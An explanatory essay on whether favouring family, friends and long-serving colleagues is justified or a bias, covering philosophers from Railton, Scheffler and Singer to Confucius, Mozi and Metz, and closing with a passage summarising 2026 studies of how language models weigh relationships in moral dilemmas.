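Suppose the father could save either his daughter or two other children. He saves his daughter because he loves her and can't change his character on the spot. Railton can say that the father has the right character and that nobody should blame him, but on Railton's view the act is still wrong. Railton gives a milder example of a man who spends money on a trip to see his unhappy wife when the money would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam. The philosopher Richard Arneson points out that this view is not contradictory, since people sometimes ought to become friends even though friendship will dispose them to do wrong. Still, the view implies that every loving relationship involves some wrongdoing, which isn't how most people think of love.

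Consequentialists could try to avoid this by treating parents' care for their own children as good in itself. But then the father should care just as much about other parents' success in caring for theirs. This theory would imply that he should let his daughter drown if doing so would help two other fathers reach their daughters.

### When knowing someone better justifies helping them first

In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Jackson (1991) argues that people should do what is likely to have good results, because nobody can be sure what their actions will lead to. He thinks people can predict results more reliably for those they know well. He compares focusing on those people to policing a football crowd. Officers who each watch one section usually do better than officers who roam the whole crowd, although every spectator's safety matters equally.

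Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose both children are struggling at school instead of drowning, and the father has an hour to help one of them. The right kind of help does 10 units of good and the wrong kind does 2 units of harm. He knows his daughter well enough to choose correctly 90 per cent of the time, but he would have to guess with the other child and would be right only half the time.

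To find the expected good, he multiplies each result by its probability and adds the products. For his daughter, this is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8. For the other child, it is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4. He should help his daughter, even though he gives both children's good equal weight. The table shows what happens when the invented facts change.

| Situation | Daughter | Other child |
|---|---|---|
| Both need help equally | 8.8 | 4.0 |
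| The other child has three times as much at stake | 8.8 | 12.0 |
| A teacher's advice makes him 95 per cent reliable with the other child | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| He has already helped his daughter for two hours | 2.2 | 4.0 |

The last row assumes that each further hour for the same child does half as much good as the one before. At his original reliability, the father should give the first hour to the other child once that child has more than 2.2 times as much at stake. The argument therefore supports considerable partiality in daily life, but less when strangers are much worse off, or when someone else already knows what those strangers need. For example, a charity with good evidence about which medicines work can make up for a donor not knowing the people who receive them.

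Jackson also gives weight to a person's character, because it affects whether good plans succeed. A father who resolved to tutor a different stranger every week might well give up within a few months. But this too depends on the facts, and on the pier both children need the same thing and the father knows what it is. If he could reach them equally easily, Jackson's argument from knowledge would give him no reason to prefer his daughter, and if the other child were slightly easier to reach, it would favour that child. The argument is therefore weakest in the case where people are most confident that he should save his daughter.

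People who think relationships matter in themselves often appeal to experience. Parents don't feel that they help their children in order to make the world better, and Keller thinks it would be depressing if they were wrong about their own reasons. Reductionists answer that a person's motive for an act needn't be what justifies it. Lange thinks the debate is at an impasse, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that reductionism has become the minority view.

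In experiments by Law and colleagues, participants disapproved of helping distant people at the expense of close ones, even when this did more good. This suggests that common moral opinion isn't simply impartiality applied to families. It doesn't refute reductionists such as Railton, who can accept that people think this way and even encourage it.

### Can people have duties they never chose?

According to the voluntarist objection, special duties limit people's freedom, so people should acquire them only by some voluntary act, such as making a promise. Scheffler (1995), in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, describes it as an objection on behalf of the people who would have to carry out the duty. For example, a daughter had no say in becoming her father's child, though he presumably had some say in becoming a parent. If she grows up and finds him drowning next to a stranger, a voluntarist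 could ask why she should owe him more.

Voluntarists can try to explain familiar duties by finding an agreement behind them. John Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by enjoying its protection. But silence counts as consent only if people know that someone is asking for their agreement and can refuse without undue hardship. A child whose parents feed her meets neither condition. Other voluntarists say that people take on duties by accepting benefits, but Scheffler notes that people don't usually see this as the source of their duties to relatives. Voluntarists must therefore either reject many duties that people recognise or misrepresent them as contracts.

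People also have duties to strangers that they never chose, such as the duty not to push a child off a pier. Voluntarists generally accept this, because they object only to unchosen special duties. They could say that general duties bind everyone alike, while the burdens of family depend on luck. Some people have one healthy parent, and others have two ill parents and a brother in prison. This is unfair, but it supports sharing the burden, perhaps through public care for the elderly, as much as it supports denying that the duty exists. Scheffler's later view also limits unchosen special duties to relationships that people have good reason to value, so a daughter wouldn't owe special care to an abusive father.

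### Do special duties favour the lucky?

The distributive objection is that special duties are unfair to people outside the relationship. Scheffler imagines three people, A, B and C, who have no ties and owe each other the same. A and B then join what he calls the In Group and acquire special duties to each other. C now has a weaker claim to their help than they have to each other's, but their claims on C are as strong as before. Since A and B already enjoy belonging to the group, it is unclear why morality should give them a second advantage.

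The unfairness to C is worse if A and B are rich. C could form a group with other poor people, but the rich would then have to help the rich first, and the poor would have to help the poor first. The objection also applies to duties that people choose, because C loses out whether or not A and B made promises to each other. In the manager's case, the contractors could argue that the employees have already had nine years of secure work, and that it is unfair to count those years again as a reason to keep them.

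Scheffler considers the defence that close relationships are among the best things in life and can't exist unless people are willing to put each other first, so morality must allow people to make such commitments. He doesn't think this will satisfy the objector. If a relationship is good for A and B, that may show that they are permitted to favour each other, but not that they are required to. C's interests also count, and count for more if C is poor. If A and B love each other, they may not need a duty to keep them together.

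Other philosophers reply that special duties add to what people owe their friends without reducing what they owe strangers. This works when a person can meet both duties. A woman who owes C ten pounds can pay it and still buy her brother lunch. But the father on the pier can't save both children, and if he acts on a duty to his daughter, the other child drowns.

Scheffler neither defends nor rejects special duties in this lecture. He thinks people still believe in them despite both objections, but also believe in the freedom and equality that the objections are based on, so the conflict is within ordinary morality. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, attribute to his later work the view that people must balance equality against special responsibilities.

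One way to answer the distributive objection is to change the circumstances around the relationship. The other child is unlucky because her father isn't on the pier. A town can't keep a parent near every child, but it can hire a lifeguard, who has the same duty to all of them. It can also tax rich families to pay for other people's schools. The objection is a strong argument for such measures, but a weaker one for telling the father to toss a coin to decide which child to save.

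### Confucians and Mohists on family

In passage 13.18 of the *Analects*, a collection of sayings attributed to Confucius, the governor of She praises a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that uprightness is found in doing so. Scholars disagree whether the word for covering up means actively hiding the crime or only keeping quiet about it.

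Confucius says that a son who protects his father is being upright, not that loyalty to a father outweighs honesty. On this reading, the relationship helps determine what a virtue such as uprightness requires. Rai and Fiske's theory has a similar implication, since they think an act is right or wrong only within some relationship. Scheffler, by contrast, thinks that special duties compete with other values.

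The *Analects* also contains an argument for giving family this importance. It describes devotion to parents and elder brothers as the root of humaneness, presumably because people first learn to care about anyone by caring about their families. A son who could hand over his father without distress may also have lost the ability to care about the owner of the sheep. Sidgwick made much the same point about natural affection, though he wanted to defend an impartial theory.

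But the owner has still lost his sheep. Han Fei, a philosopher of the third century BC, told a version in which a minister executes the son for betraying his father, after which people stop reporting crimes. He concluded that loyalty to a father can conflict with loyalty to the ruler, and that a state can't reward both. Mencius, a Confucian philosopher, imagined what the sage emperor Shun would do if his father committed murder. Shun wouldn't stop the judge from arresting him, but would give up the throne and flee with his father to the coast. Mencius seems to think that a son may protect a guilty father, but that a ruler may not use his office to do it. Participants in McManus and colleagues' study drew a similar line when they judged Debbie, the professor who had to choose between a relative's daughter and another student.

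The Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mozi, thought that favouring one's own caused most social harm. In their view, rulers attack other states and families rob other families because they care only about their own side. The Mohists wanted people to care impartially instead, and they offered an argument meant to persuade even those who disagreed. A soldier leaving for a dangerous war has to entrust his parents, wife and children to one of two friends. One cares for other people's families as he does for his own, and the other cares only for his own. They argued that the soldier will choose the impartial friend, even if he has always ridiculed impartiality.

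The soldier would probably choose the impartial friend, but his choice doesn't show that he should be impartial himself. He wants his family to be safe, which is a partial reason for wanting an impartial friend. The same issue arises with the leaders in Everett and colleagues' study, since people can want impartiality from whoever controls the help they need and still hope their friends will favour them. The soldier also has an option the Mohists leave out, since an ordinary friend who loves his own children best but keeps his promises would do.

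A further Mohist argument, which is harder to dismiss, makes a transactional case for impartiality that starts from love of one's parents. A devoted son wants other people to treat his parents well, and they are more likely to do so if he treats their parents well first. If every family looks after only its own, each will be less safe than if they all look after one another. The argument shows that people who favour their own families have good reason to support fair laws and help their neighbours, though not that they must love everyone equally.

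Mencius accused Mozi of denying that people have fathers. The accusation seems unfair, because the Mohists still expected fathers to be kind and sons to be devoted, and they thought society needed both. A Mohist could let the father save his daughter for roughly Goodin's reason, which is that everyone benefits when parents look after their children.

### An African theory of relationships

Thaddeus Metz gives relationships a larger role. In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), he draws on ideas from many sub-Saharan societies, such as the saying that a person is a person through other persons. He proposes that acts are right insofar as they produce harmony and reduce discord. Harmony combines shared identity and solidarity. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we" and pursue common ends, and they show solidarity when they care about each other's welfare and act on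 that concern.

Most of the philosophers above start with individuals and ask whether a relationship adds anything to what they owe each other. Metz starts with relationships and uses them to explain morality in general, including why it is wrong to deceive or steal from a stranger. A thief treats his victim as an enemy, which is close to the opposite of sharing a way of life and caring for each other. The theory also deals well with the two burglars, who show solidarity with each other but whose partnership sets them against everyone they rob.

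In later work, including *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022), Metz holds that people must respect everyone's capacity for harmonious relationships, rather than produce as much harmony as possible. Both children have that capacity, so both have a claim to rescue. But the father already has a harmonious relationship with his daughter, and he would fail to honour it if he treated her like a stranger. If the aim were to produce as much harmony as possible, he might have to abandon her whenever this would bring more people together elsewhere.

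Metz's theory might let the manager favour her long-serving employees for a similar reason, but only if they and the firm had shared goals and cared about each other. Nine years of keeping to oneself and collecting a wage would count for little. The contractors could have become part of the firm's common life in eight months if the manager had invited them in. If she kept them out of meetings and then dismissed them for not belonging, she would be holding her own failure to include them against them.

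## Is it a bias to favour people one is tied to?

A bias is a systematic departure from a correct standard, so anyone who calls the manager biased for keeping her long-serving employees has to say what an unbiased manager would have done. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends an account of this kind in *Bias* (2022), and Johnson explains in *Varieties of Bias* (2024) that Kelly means a genuine norm, not just a rule someone happens to hold. For example, a referee who calls extra fouls on the visiting team is biased because he should treat both teams alike.

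The same state of mind can be a bias in one person and not in another. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) repeats its example of Frieda, who is convinced before a trial that the defendant is guilty. She is biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw him commit the crime.

Defining bias as a systematic departure from a standard is probably too broad. Johnson points out that someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs from a standard systematically without being biased. *Bias*, a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a referee who is incompetent rather than biased because he always calls the same foul wrongly, but equally often for both teams. Still, criticizing someone as biased requires a standard that they have departed from.

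The word "bias" also has a neutral sense. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, which printed an excerpt from Kelly's book, the word's current meanings come from lawn bowls, where makers weighted each ball on one side to make it roll in a curve. Johnson uses "bias" neutrally for assumptions that take people beyond what their evidence settles, such as the visual system's assumption that light comes from above. In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), Berker argues against recognising a neutral sense, and Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) replies to him. Every loving parent is biased in the neutral sense, but it doesn't follow that any of them should stop favouring their children. People who call partiality a bias usually mean to criticise it, so they need a norm that it violates.

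Even then, the criticism may not be decisive, because Kelly thinks morality sometimes requires bias. Public Discourse illustrates this with a basketball referee whose family will be murdered unless he fixes a game. He should fix it, even though doing so would make him a biased referee.

### Three standards for the manager

One possible standard is to give equal interests equal weight. If the employees and the contractors would suffer equally from losing their jobs, the manager can keep either group without violating it. She gives the employees extra weight only if she would still keep them when they had less to lose than the contractors. Suppose each contractor would be out of work for six months and each employee for five. If she still keeps the employees because of their nine years, she is treating a month of an employee's hardship as worse than a month of a contractor's. If she does this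 regularly, she is biased by this standard.

Another standard is consistency, or treating like cases alike. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the cases have to be alike in relevant ways, since a basketball team isn't biased when it hires better players over worse ones. Whether the two groups are alike therefore depends on whether length of service is relevant, which consistency can't settle. If it is irrelevant, the manager should not favour either group because of it. Consistency can still be used to catch a manager who counts nine years of service for the people she likes and ignores it for the others. It also permits treating everyone equally badly. The review mentions Vince Lombardi, a football coach who treated all his players like dogs, according to one of them.

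The remaining standard is what the manager would endorse on reflection. If she learned that she had kept people because she eats lunch with them, and would be ashamed to give that reason, she has failed by her own standards, like the people who expect to protect a guilty friend more than they think they should. But this standard is too lenient, since a committed racist can reflect for years and still approve of what he does. Kelly also discusses the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see less bias in themselves than in others. Johnson suggests this happens partly because people judge their own conduct by norms they already accept.

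| Why she keeps the employees | Equal weight for equal interests | Like cases alike | Her own reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would be out of work for longer | Not biased | Not biased if she would count the same loss for contractors | Probably not biased |
| They have served for nine years | Biased if she would keep them even when the contractors had more to lose | Depends on whether service is relevant | Depends on the manager |
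| She eats lunch with them | Biased on the same condition | Biased unless friendship is relevant to layoffs | Biased if she would reject this reason |

Of the three standards, only equal weight makes loyalty to long-serving staff a bias regardless of what the manager thinks about long service. Anyone who calls such loyalty a bias therefore has to defend that standard against people who believe in special obligations.

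### The case for calling partiality a bias

The best-known argument, about distance, comes from Singer's (1972) *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, written in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million refugees from East Bengal destitute. Singer argued that if people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. The principle doesn't depend on distance, so it applies equally to a child ten yards away and a refugee ten thousand miles away.

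Most people would feel far worse about ignoring the child in the pond than about ignoring a stranger far away. Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, suggested in 2003 that evolution explains the difference. Our ancestors could sometimes save a person in front of them but could not save a stranger on the other side of the world, so they would have developed strong feelings about nearby emergencies and had no use for similar feelings about distant ones. If this is right, the difference in feeling reflects how our ancestors lived and isn't good evidence that people owe less to those far away.

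Being far away is different from being unrelated, though. The child in the pond may be a stranger too, so the example doesn't show that family or friendship is irrelevant. In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) says he knows of nobody who has disputed his claim about distance itself, but he reports that several critics objected that people have special obligations to family, friends, neighbours and fellow citizens.

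Singer begins his answer with a list that Henry Sidgwick drew up in Victorian England. Sidgwick thought everyone would agree that people owe particular kindness to their parents, spouses and children, to friends, to those who have done them services, to neighbours and fellow countrymen, and perhaps to members of their own race. Singer adds a passage from Himmler, who demanded loyalty to people of his own blood and complete indifference to everyone else. Many people once found it obvious that they should put their own race first. If the strength of that conviction didn't justify favouring their race, the strength of people's convictions about their families or fellow citizens doesn't justify favouring them either.

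This argument is powerful because it doesn't depend on any theory about where the convictions came from. It means that people who defend a tie must give some reason for it besides how strongly they feel, but it doesn't show that every tie is as bad a reason for favouring someone as race is.

### The evolutionary debunking argument

A debunking argument explains why people hold a belief in order to show that they have no good reason for it. *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) uses one to defend impartiality. Applied to family and friends, the argument is as follows.

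1. People believe that they should favour their relatives and friends because natural selection disposed them to.
2. Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures leave descendants, whether or not the beliefs it produces are true.
3. If a belief comes from a process that doesn't track the truth, and nothing else supports it, people aren't justified in holding it.
4. Nothing else supports the belief that people should favour their relatives and friends.
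5. So people aren't justified in believing it.

The evolutionary claim is easiest to accept for parents and children. It is less obvious for employees of nine years, because humans did not evolve in firms, but Singer thinks evolution can also explain why people feel gratitude and return favours. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, warns against confidence here. He observes that people's opinions about which moral beliefs evolution explains tend to match the moral views they already held.

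The claim that nothing else supports partiality is more doubtful. Goodin's argument that children do better when particular adults are responsible for them doesn't rely on anyone's feelings about their own child. The conclusion is also only about whether the belief is justified, since, as Kahane stresses, a belief can have a disreputable origin and still be true.

To support impartiality, de Lazari-Radek and Singer also need the belief in equal concern to survive the same test, and they think it does. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason because reasoning is useful, but people can also use it to discover truths that don't help them reproduce. One such truth, in their view, is that one person's good matters no more than another's.

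Kahane grants all this but argues that it isn't enough. The principle that everyone's good matters equally doesn't specify what is good for anyone, so people can't use it to decide what to do until they add something, such as the belief that pain is bad. Yet few moral beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation than that one. Kahane quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who asks how many descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed breaking its bones. If having an evolutionary explanation debunks the belief that parents should favour their children, it should also debunk the belief that suffering is bad. An impartial person would then have a duty to promote everyone's good equally but wouldn't know what that good was.

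Kahane considers several ways de Lazari-Radek and Singer could defend the belief that pain is bad against an evolutionary challenge, and argues that each also helps the defenders of partiality. They could say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, but many people think reason also confirms that parents should put their children first. They could say that we are entitled to rely on a conviction this firm, but many people are just as sure that parents should put their children first. They could deny that evolution explains the belief about pain, but a disposition to favour your own children gives no evolutionary advantage unless you also have some idea of what is good for them, so the two must have been selected together. Finally, they could give up the idea that moral truth is independent of our attitudes, but then evolution would threaten neither belief.

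The debunker's most promising reply may be one that Kahane discusses in a footnote. Perhaps people can tell that pain is bad by feeling it, without relying on evolution or argument, whereas nobody can feel directly that parents have special duties. Kahane answers that introspection shows us what pain is like, but not that it is bad in the objective sense these philosophers have in mind. His answer is reasonable, but many people will find it harder to doubt that agony is bad than that a mother should put her son first. If the debunker relies on that difference in confidence, however, the argument no longer depends on evolution.

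Belief in impartiality might itself have a debunking explanation. Kahane mentions that it could serve a useful social function, and the Mohists' example of the soldier suggests one, because someone who seems impartial is a good person to trust with your family. There is no strong evidence for this explanation, but the one for partiality is also partly guesswork, so debunking arguments don't clearly favour impartiality. The case of race is still a better challenge to partiality than the evolutionary argument is.

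### How much partiality Singer accepts

Singer's own test is whether people can justify a kind of partiality from an impartial point of view. He follows the philosopher R. M. Hare, who distinguished two levels of moral thinking. In daily life people should rely on simple principles, because they would often make mistakes if they tried to work out the consequences of every act. In calmer moments they should ask whether those principles do the most good.

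Singer thinks parents are justified in favouring their own children, because suppressing parental love would take constant coercion and make both parents and children worse off. Some early Israeli kibbutzim raised all children together in a children's house and frowned on parents who showed special love for their own, but mothers crept in at night to kiss their sleeping children. He also thinks favouring friends is justified, because few people can live happily without friendship. He rejects favouring one's own race, because it has caused terrible harm, has done little good to make up for it, and can be reduced.

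"Those who have rendered services" also pass. Singer thinks gratitude is valuable because it encourages people to return favours, which makes cooperation possible. A policy of protecting long-serving staff could pass for the same reason, because employees will put more effort into a firm that rewards past service. Singer, one of the most famous critics of partiality, therefore has grounds to approve of the manager's choice, though he would want only as much partiality as these benefits require, and generous severance pay might be enough.

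Hare's disagreement with philosophers such as Scheffler, who think relationships matter in themselves, shows up when the benefits disappear. Suppose the firm is closing next year and nobody outside will ever learn how it treated its staff. Honouring nine years of service will then do little to encourage cooperation. Hare could still advise the manager to keep to a generally good habit, but he would have no deeper reason to offer. If the nine years matter in themselves, they matter as much as before.

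### Do relationships matter only to particularists?

Westover presents the dispute over bias as one between principlism and particularism. In his account, principlists believe in universal principles and regard reasoning from relationships as arbitrary favouritism, while particularists think moral relevance depends on the circumstances and accept that relationships create obligations. This account combines the question of whether morality consists of general principles with the separate question of whether relationships are morally relevant.

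In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, including to keep promises, repair wrongs one has done, return services, help others and avoid harming them. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each counts whenever it applies, but a weightier duty can override it. He objected that utilitarians treat other people only as possible beneficiaries of our acts, when they may also be our creditors, spouses, children or friends.

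A principle such as "keep faith with those who relied on you" fits easily on Ross's list. It is universal, because it names no one and applies to every manager and employee, but it gives different people duties to different people, just as "pay your debts" does. Singer conflates universalisability with impartiality and equality in his 1972 article when he writes that any principle of "impartiality, universalizability, equality, or whatever" forbids discriminating by distance. The principle that all children should look after their own parents is universalisable, yet it doesn't require anyone to give all parents equal weight.

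The book that Westover cites for principlism is the standard work on principles in medical ethics, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Even this book distinguishes a general duty to help anyone from specific duties to particular people, such as one's children, friends or patients.

Particularism doesn't guarantee that relationships matter. Jonathan Dancy, its leading defender, thinks that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against it. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to her, but not if you find out that she stole it from a library. A particularist can treat nine years of service the same way. It might be a reason to keep a team of nurses together, but a reason to split up a police squad whose members have started covering for each other.

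A follower of Ross could explain the police squad differently, by saying that loyalty counts there too but the duty to protect the public outweighs it. The two philosophers would recommend the same thing, which suggests that the manager can decide without knowing which of them is right. She does need to know whether nine years of service count in a layoff, but a utilitarian with one principle, a pluralist with seven and a particularist with none could each answer yes or no.

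### Why a tie isn't like a name or a photograph

Westover groups relationships with other details that change people's judgments, such as whether the description names a victim. People tend to help known individuals more than unnamed ones, which psychologists call the identified victim effect. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) found that people gave about twice as much after reading about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people.

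Rokia's story gave donors more information than just her name. An earlier study by Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by asking for donations to house a poor family. Some people heard that the charity had already selected the family, and others that it would select one soon. Neither group learned which family it was, but the first gave more. It is hard to think of a moral principle that would justify this difference.

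Westover's materials have the same difficulty as Rokia's story. One version of a layoff concerns "50 employees in manufacturing division", and the other concerns Maria Rodriguez, a single mother of three with twelve years at the firm, and 49 colleagues. A manager who protects Maria's group may be responding to her name, her children's needs or her service, and only the response to her name is clearly a candidate for the identified victim effect.

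Names affect the manager's judgment because of what somebody chose to tell her, so she can try to correct any distortion by giving everyone in both groups a name and a photograph. The contractors would then have names and faces too, and any advantage that came from naming only the other group should disappear. The nine-year tie would remain a difference between the groups even if she knew the full history of both.

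The people affected can also appeal to a tie, but not to the fact that someone knows their name. An employee who turned down another job because the firm told her she had a future there can say, "You let me rely on you", but it would be strange for her to say, "You had seen my photograph". Ties often consist of things people have done, such as making promises, accepting help or working together, and people already accept that such acts can change what they owe.

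It doesn't follow that names should have no effect. The philosophers Westover calls particularists might say that people's error is to respond too little to the number 50, and that a name makes them care as much as they should have from the start. But people who accept this view should still want the manager to care equally about those nobody has named. When Small and colleagues taught participants about the effect, the participants gave less to Rokia but no more to the others, so knowing about a bias doesn't always lead people to the better response.

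Some ties are hardly a better reason to favour someone than a photograph is. Two people may feel close because their desks are next to each other, and racists have often described race as a bond of blood. But a white employer and a white applicant who have never met have no promise, work or history in common. This gives a reason, which Singer's list alone doesn't, to treat nine years of service differently from skin colour, though it doesn't prove that every shared history creates a duty.

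### Whose tie, and whose money?

Unlike the father on the pier, who risks his own life and clothes, the manager must also consider that she is spending a firm's money. If she keeps a friend who costs $20,000 a year more than the person she dismisses, the owners pay the difference. Her freedom to be generous with her own salary doesn't entitle her to be generous with the owners' money.

One way to separate the ties she may count from those she may not is to imagine that she resigns tomorrow. Her successor would still have to take the employees' nine years of service into account, because they gave those years to the firm. He would also inherit any promise she had the authority to make on its behalf, but not her ties to her cousins or lunch companions. If she had no authority to promise the contractors two years of work, she still owes them something for persuading them to leave secure jobs,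 such as an apology and serious help in finding new ones. But she can't simply charge the cost to her employer.

This test is rough. A firm may have made a bad promise, or rewarded years of loyalty among people who hid each other's mistakes, and a successor would be right to examine such ties before honouring them. But the test shows why objections to nepotism don't automatically apply to long service, since nepotism uses the organisation's resources for the personal ties of the person in charge.

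Many people would say that the manager works for the owners and should consider only their interests. The economist Milton Friedman defended a version of this view in 1970, though he thought managers should make money within the law and ethical custom. Ethical custom presumably includes keeping promises, so even Friedman's manager can't ignore what the firm has told its staff. But she would need a commitment or a benefit to the owners to justify favouring someone she is tied to, and nine pleasant years might not provide either.

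R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) set out the main alternative, stakeholder theory. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect the organisation's aims or is affected by its pursuit of them, and managers should take account of all stakeholders, including employees, suppliers and customers. Westover cites Freeman on the side of impartial principles, but the theory is partial in one respect, since it directs managers to people with a stake in their firm rather than to whoever in the world needs help most. It doesn't settle the manager's choice, because the employees and the contractors are both stakeholders. She would still need a reason, such as reliance or a promise, to rank one group above the other.

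Roles can also forbid partiality that would otherwise be admirable. A review in Public Discourse describes a mother at a swimming pool who saves a stranger's child instead of her own because that child had better prospects. The reviewer expects most readers to find her callous, but thinks the same choice would be tragic, not callous, if she were the lifeguard. Thomas Jefferson praised George Washington because neither family nor friendship could bias his decisions, which is high praise for a president but would be alarming to hear about a father.

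The ethics rules for US executive branch employees show how an organisation can handle such conflicts. Under section 2635.502, an official should generally stay out of a matter if a close relative or a member of her household is a party to it and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. The same applies if the party is an organisation she worked for within the past year. She can still take part if she discloses the connection and the agency authorises her to.

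The rule gives her brother's case to someone else, so that nobody has to find out whether she would decide it fairly. It doesn't imply that she would decide it badly or that she is wrong to love him. The rule is sensible even for people who believe strongly in family duties, because the bias blind spot makes officials poor judges of their own fairness, and the public can't observe their reasoning. A separate federal law goes further and bars officials from hiring or promoting their relatives, including first cousins, in the agencies where they serve.

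The same government that forbids officials to favour their cousins must by law consider length of service when it lays people off, along with the type of appointment, military service and performance ratings. The law could have several purposes, including rewarding past work. A seniority rule also makes it harder for a manager to keep her friends and present the choice as her professional judgment, so counting employees' ties to the organisation can limit the influence of her personal ties.

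## Do language models weigh relationships as people do?

The manager could also ask a chatbot which group to keep. Chatbots run on language models, AI systems that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of human writing. That writing both defends and condemns people who put their families first, so it is hard to guess how much a relationship will count in a model's answer.

Researchers published two studies on this question in 2026. In one, relationships changed the models' answers, but apparently less than they changed people's. In the other, models predicted that people would often shield a guilty friend or relative, but when asked what they would do themselves, the models answered that they would report the crime. Both results depend heavily on the wording of the dilemmas.

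### When the hostages are your family

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas with a case for breaking a moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law". In one, a criminal gang is holding a group of hostages, and the model must decide whether to kill the gang's leader, which is the only way to save them.

The researchers then changed one thing about the dilemma and asked again. In the relational version of the hostage story, the hostages are "your family". A second version keeps the strangers but adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, and a third adds a recording of their terrified screams. Not every dilemma allowed all three changes, so of the 302 in the final set, 178 had a relational version and 108 had all three.

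Sauter and Schirmer measured the effect of a relationship by taking the probability that a model breaks the rule in the relational version and subtracting the probability that it does so in the original. If a model kills the leader in 12 of 60 answers when the hostages are strangers and in 18 of 60 when they are family, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3, a shift of ten percentage points. They collected 60 answers to each version because a model's choice can depend on trivial things such as which option comes first. They used three phrasings of the question, put the options in both orders and repeated each combination ten times.

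For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma, so nobody could directly compare a stranger with a relative. The share of people who chose to break the rule was used in place of the model's probability. The table gives the average shifts. The shifts for models are calculated from the figures Sauter and Schirmer report for each company, and cover the 108 dilemmas that have all three altered versions.

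| What the altered version adds | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The good that breaking the rule would do | 0.083 | 0.10 |
| A vivid description of suffering | 0.105 | 0.06 |
| A close relationship | 0.122 | 0.05 |

People shifted their answers most when the dilemma involved someone close to them, while models shifted least in those dilemmas. The order among people is uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.19 for relationships and from 0.04 to 0.13 for consequences, so the true effects could be equal or reversed. People were also told to go with their gut feeling. Sauter and Schirmer point out that people may need slower thinking to appreciate consequences than to feel the pull of a relative. With more time, they might have answered more like the models. Most of the people surveyed were also European and under 35.

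People and models also faced different sets of dilemmas, which weakens the comparison further, but this probably doesn't explain why models gave relationships less weight than consequences. The survey's 20 dilemmas involved four moral rules, and under each rule the models shifted less for relationships than for consequences. For "Do not kill", the shifts were 0.041 for relationships and 0.101 for consequences.

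A better explanation may be that the altered versions differ in how explicit they are. The consequentialist version adds about ten words that give the reader a reason to break the rule. The relational version replaces "a group of hostages" with "your family" and leaves the reader to infer why that should matter. Models may respond more to a reason when it is stated, in which case a sentence about what you owe your family might have changed their answers more. Sauter and Schirmer didn't test this. They also didn't include a version with an irrelevant change, such as a different day of the week, so it is unclear how much any rewording would have changed the answers.

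Individual models varied widely around these averages. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded most strongly to suffering and relationships. Two large models from DeepSeek averaged a shift of 0.107 for relationships, close to the human figure of 0.122. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, averaged only 0.031. Larger models may give relationships more weight, but the two largest models of publicly known size both came from DeepSeek, so something else about how DeepSeek trains its models could be responsible.

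Two groups can also have the same average shift for different reasons. If models weighed relationships as people do, a relationship should matter most to them in the same dilemmas where it matters most to people. Sauter and Schirmer checked this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if people and a model rank the 20 dilemmas in the same order and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. For relationships, the correlation ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across models and averaged about 0.18. It was 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.03 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Only one model exceeded 0.45, roughly the threshold for statistical significance with 20 dilemmas.

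The weak match may come from noise in the human data rather than from the models. If the 132 people divided evenly among the four versions, about 33 saw each version of a dilemma. With groups that small, chance alone would typically move the difference between two versions by about 12 percentage points, as much as the average effect of a relationship. Even a model that weighed relationships exactly as people do would match such noisy data poorly. A survey of a few thousand people could settle which explanation is right.

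Sauter and Schirmer also read through individual dilemmas and noticed that people's judgments shifted a great deal when the relationship made them responsible for someone, as when they could break a law for a parent instead of a stranger. Many models shifted less or inconsistently. People hardly shifted when a family tie seemed too weak to override a professional duty, but models often did. Participants drew the same distinction earlier when they wanted John to help his cousin but wanted Debbie, the professor, not to favour her cousin's daughter. If the observation holds up in a larger sample, models give relationships too little weight in some roles and too much in others, and making them shift more on average wouldn't fix that.

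### Would a model report your best friend, or someone else's?

In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) asked models about relatives and friends who commit crimes, whereas the relative in the hostage story is in danger and has done nothing wrong. Their study adapts the whistleblower's dilemma that Waytz and colleagues gave to people.

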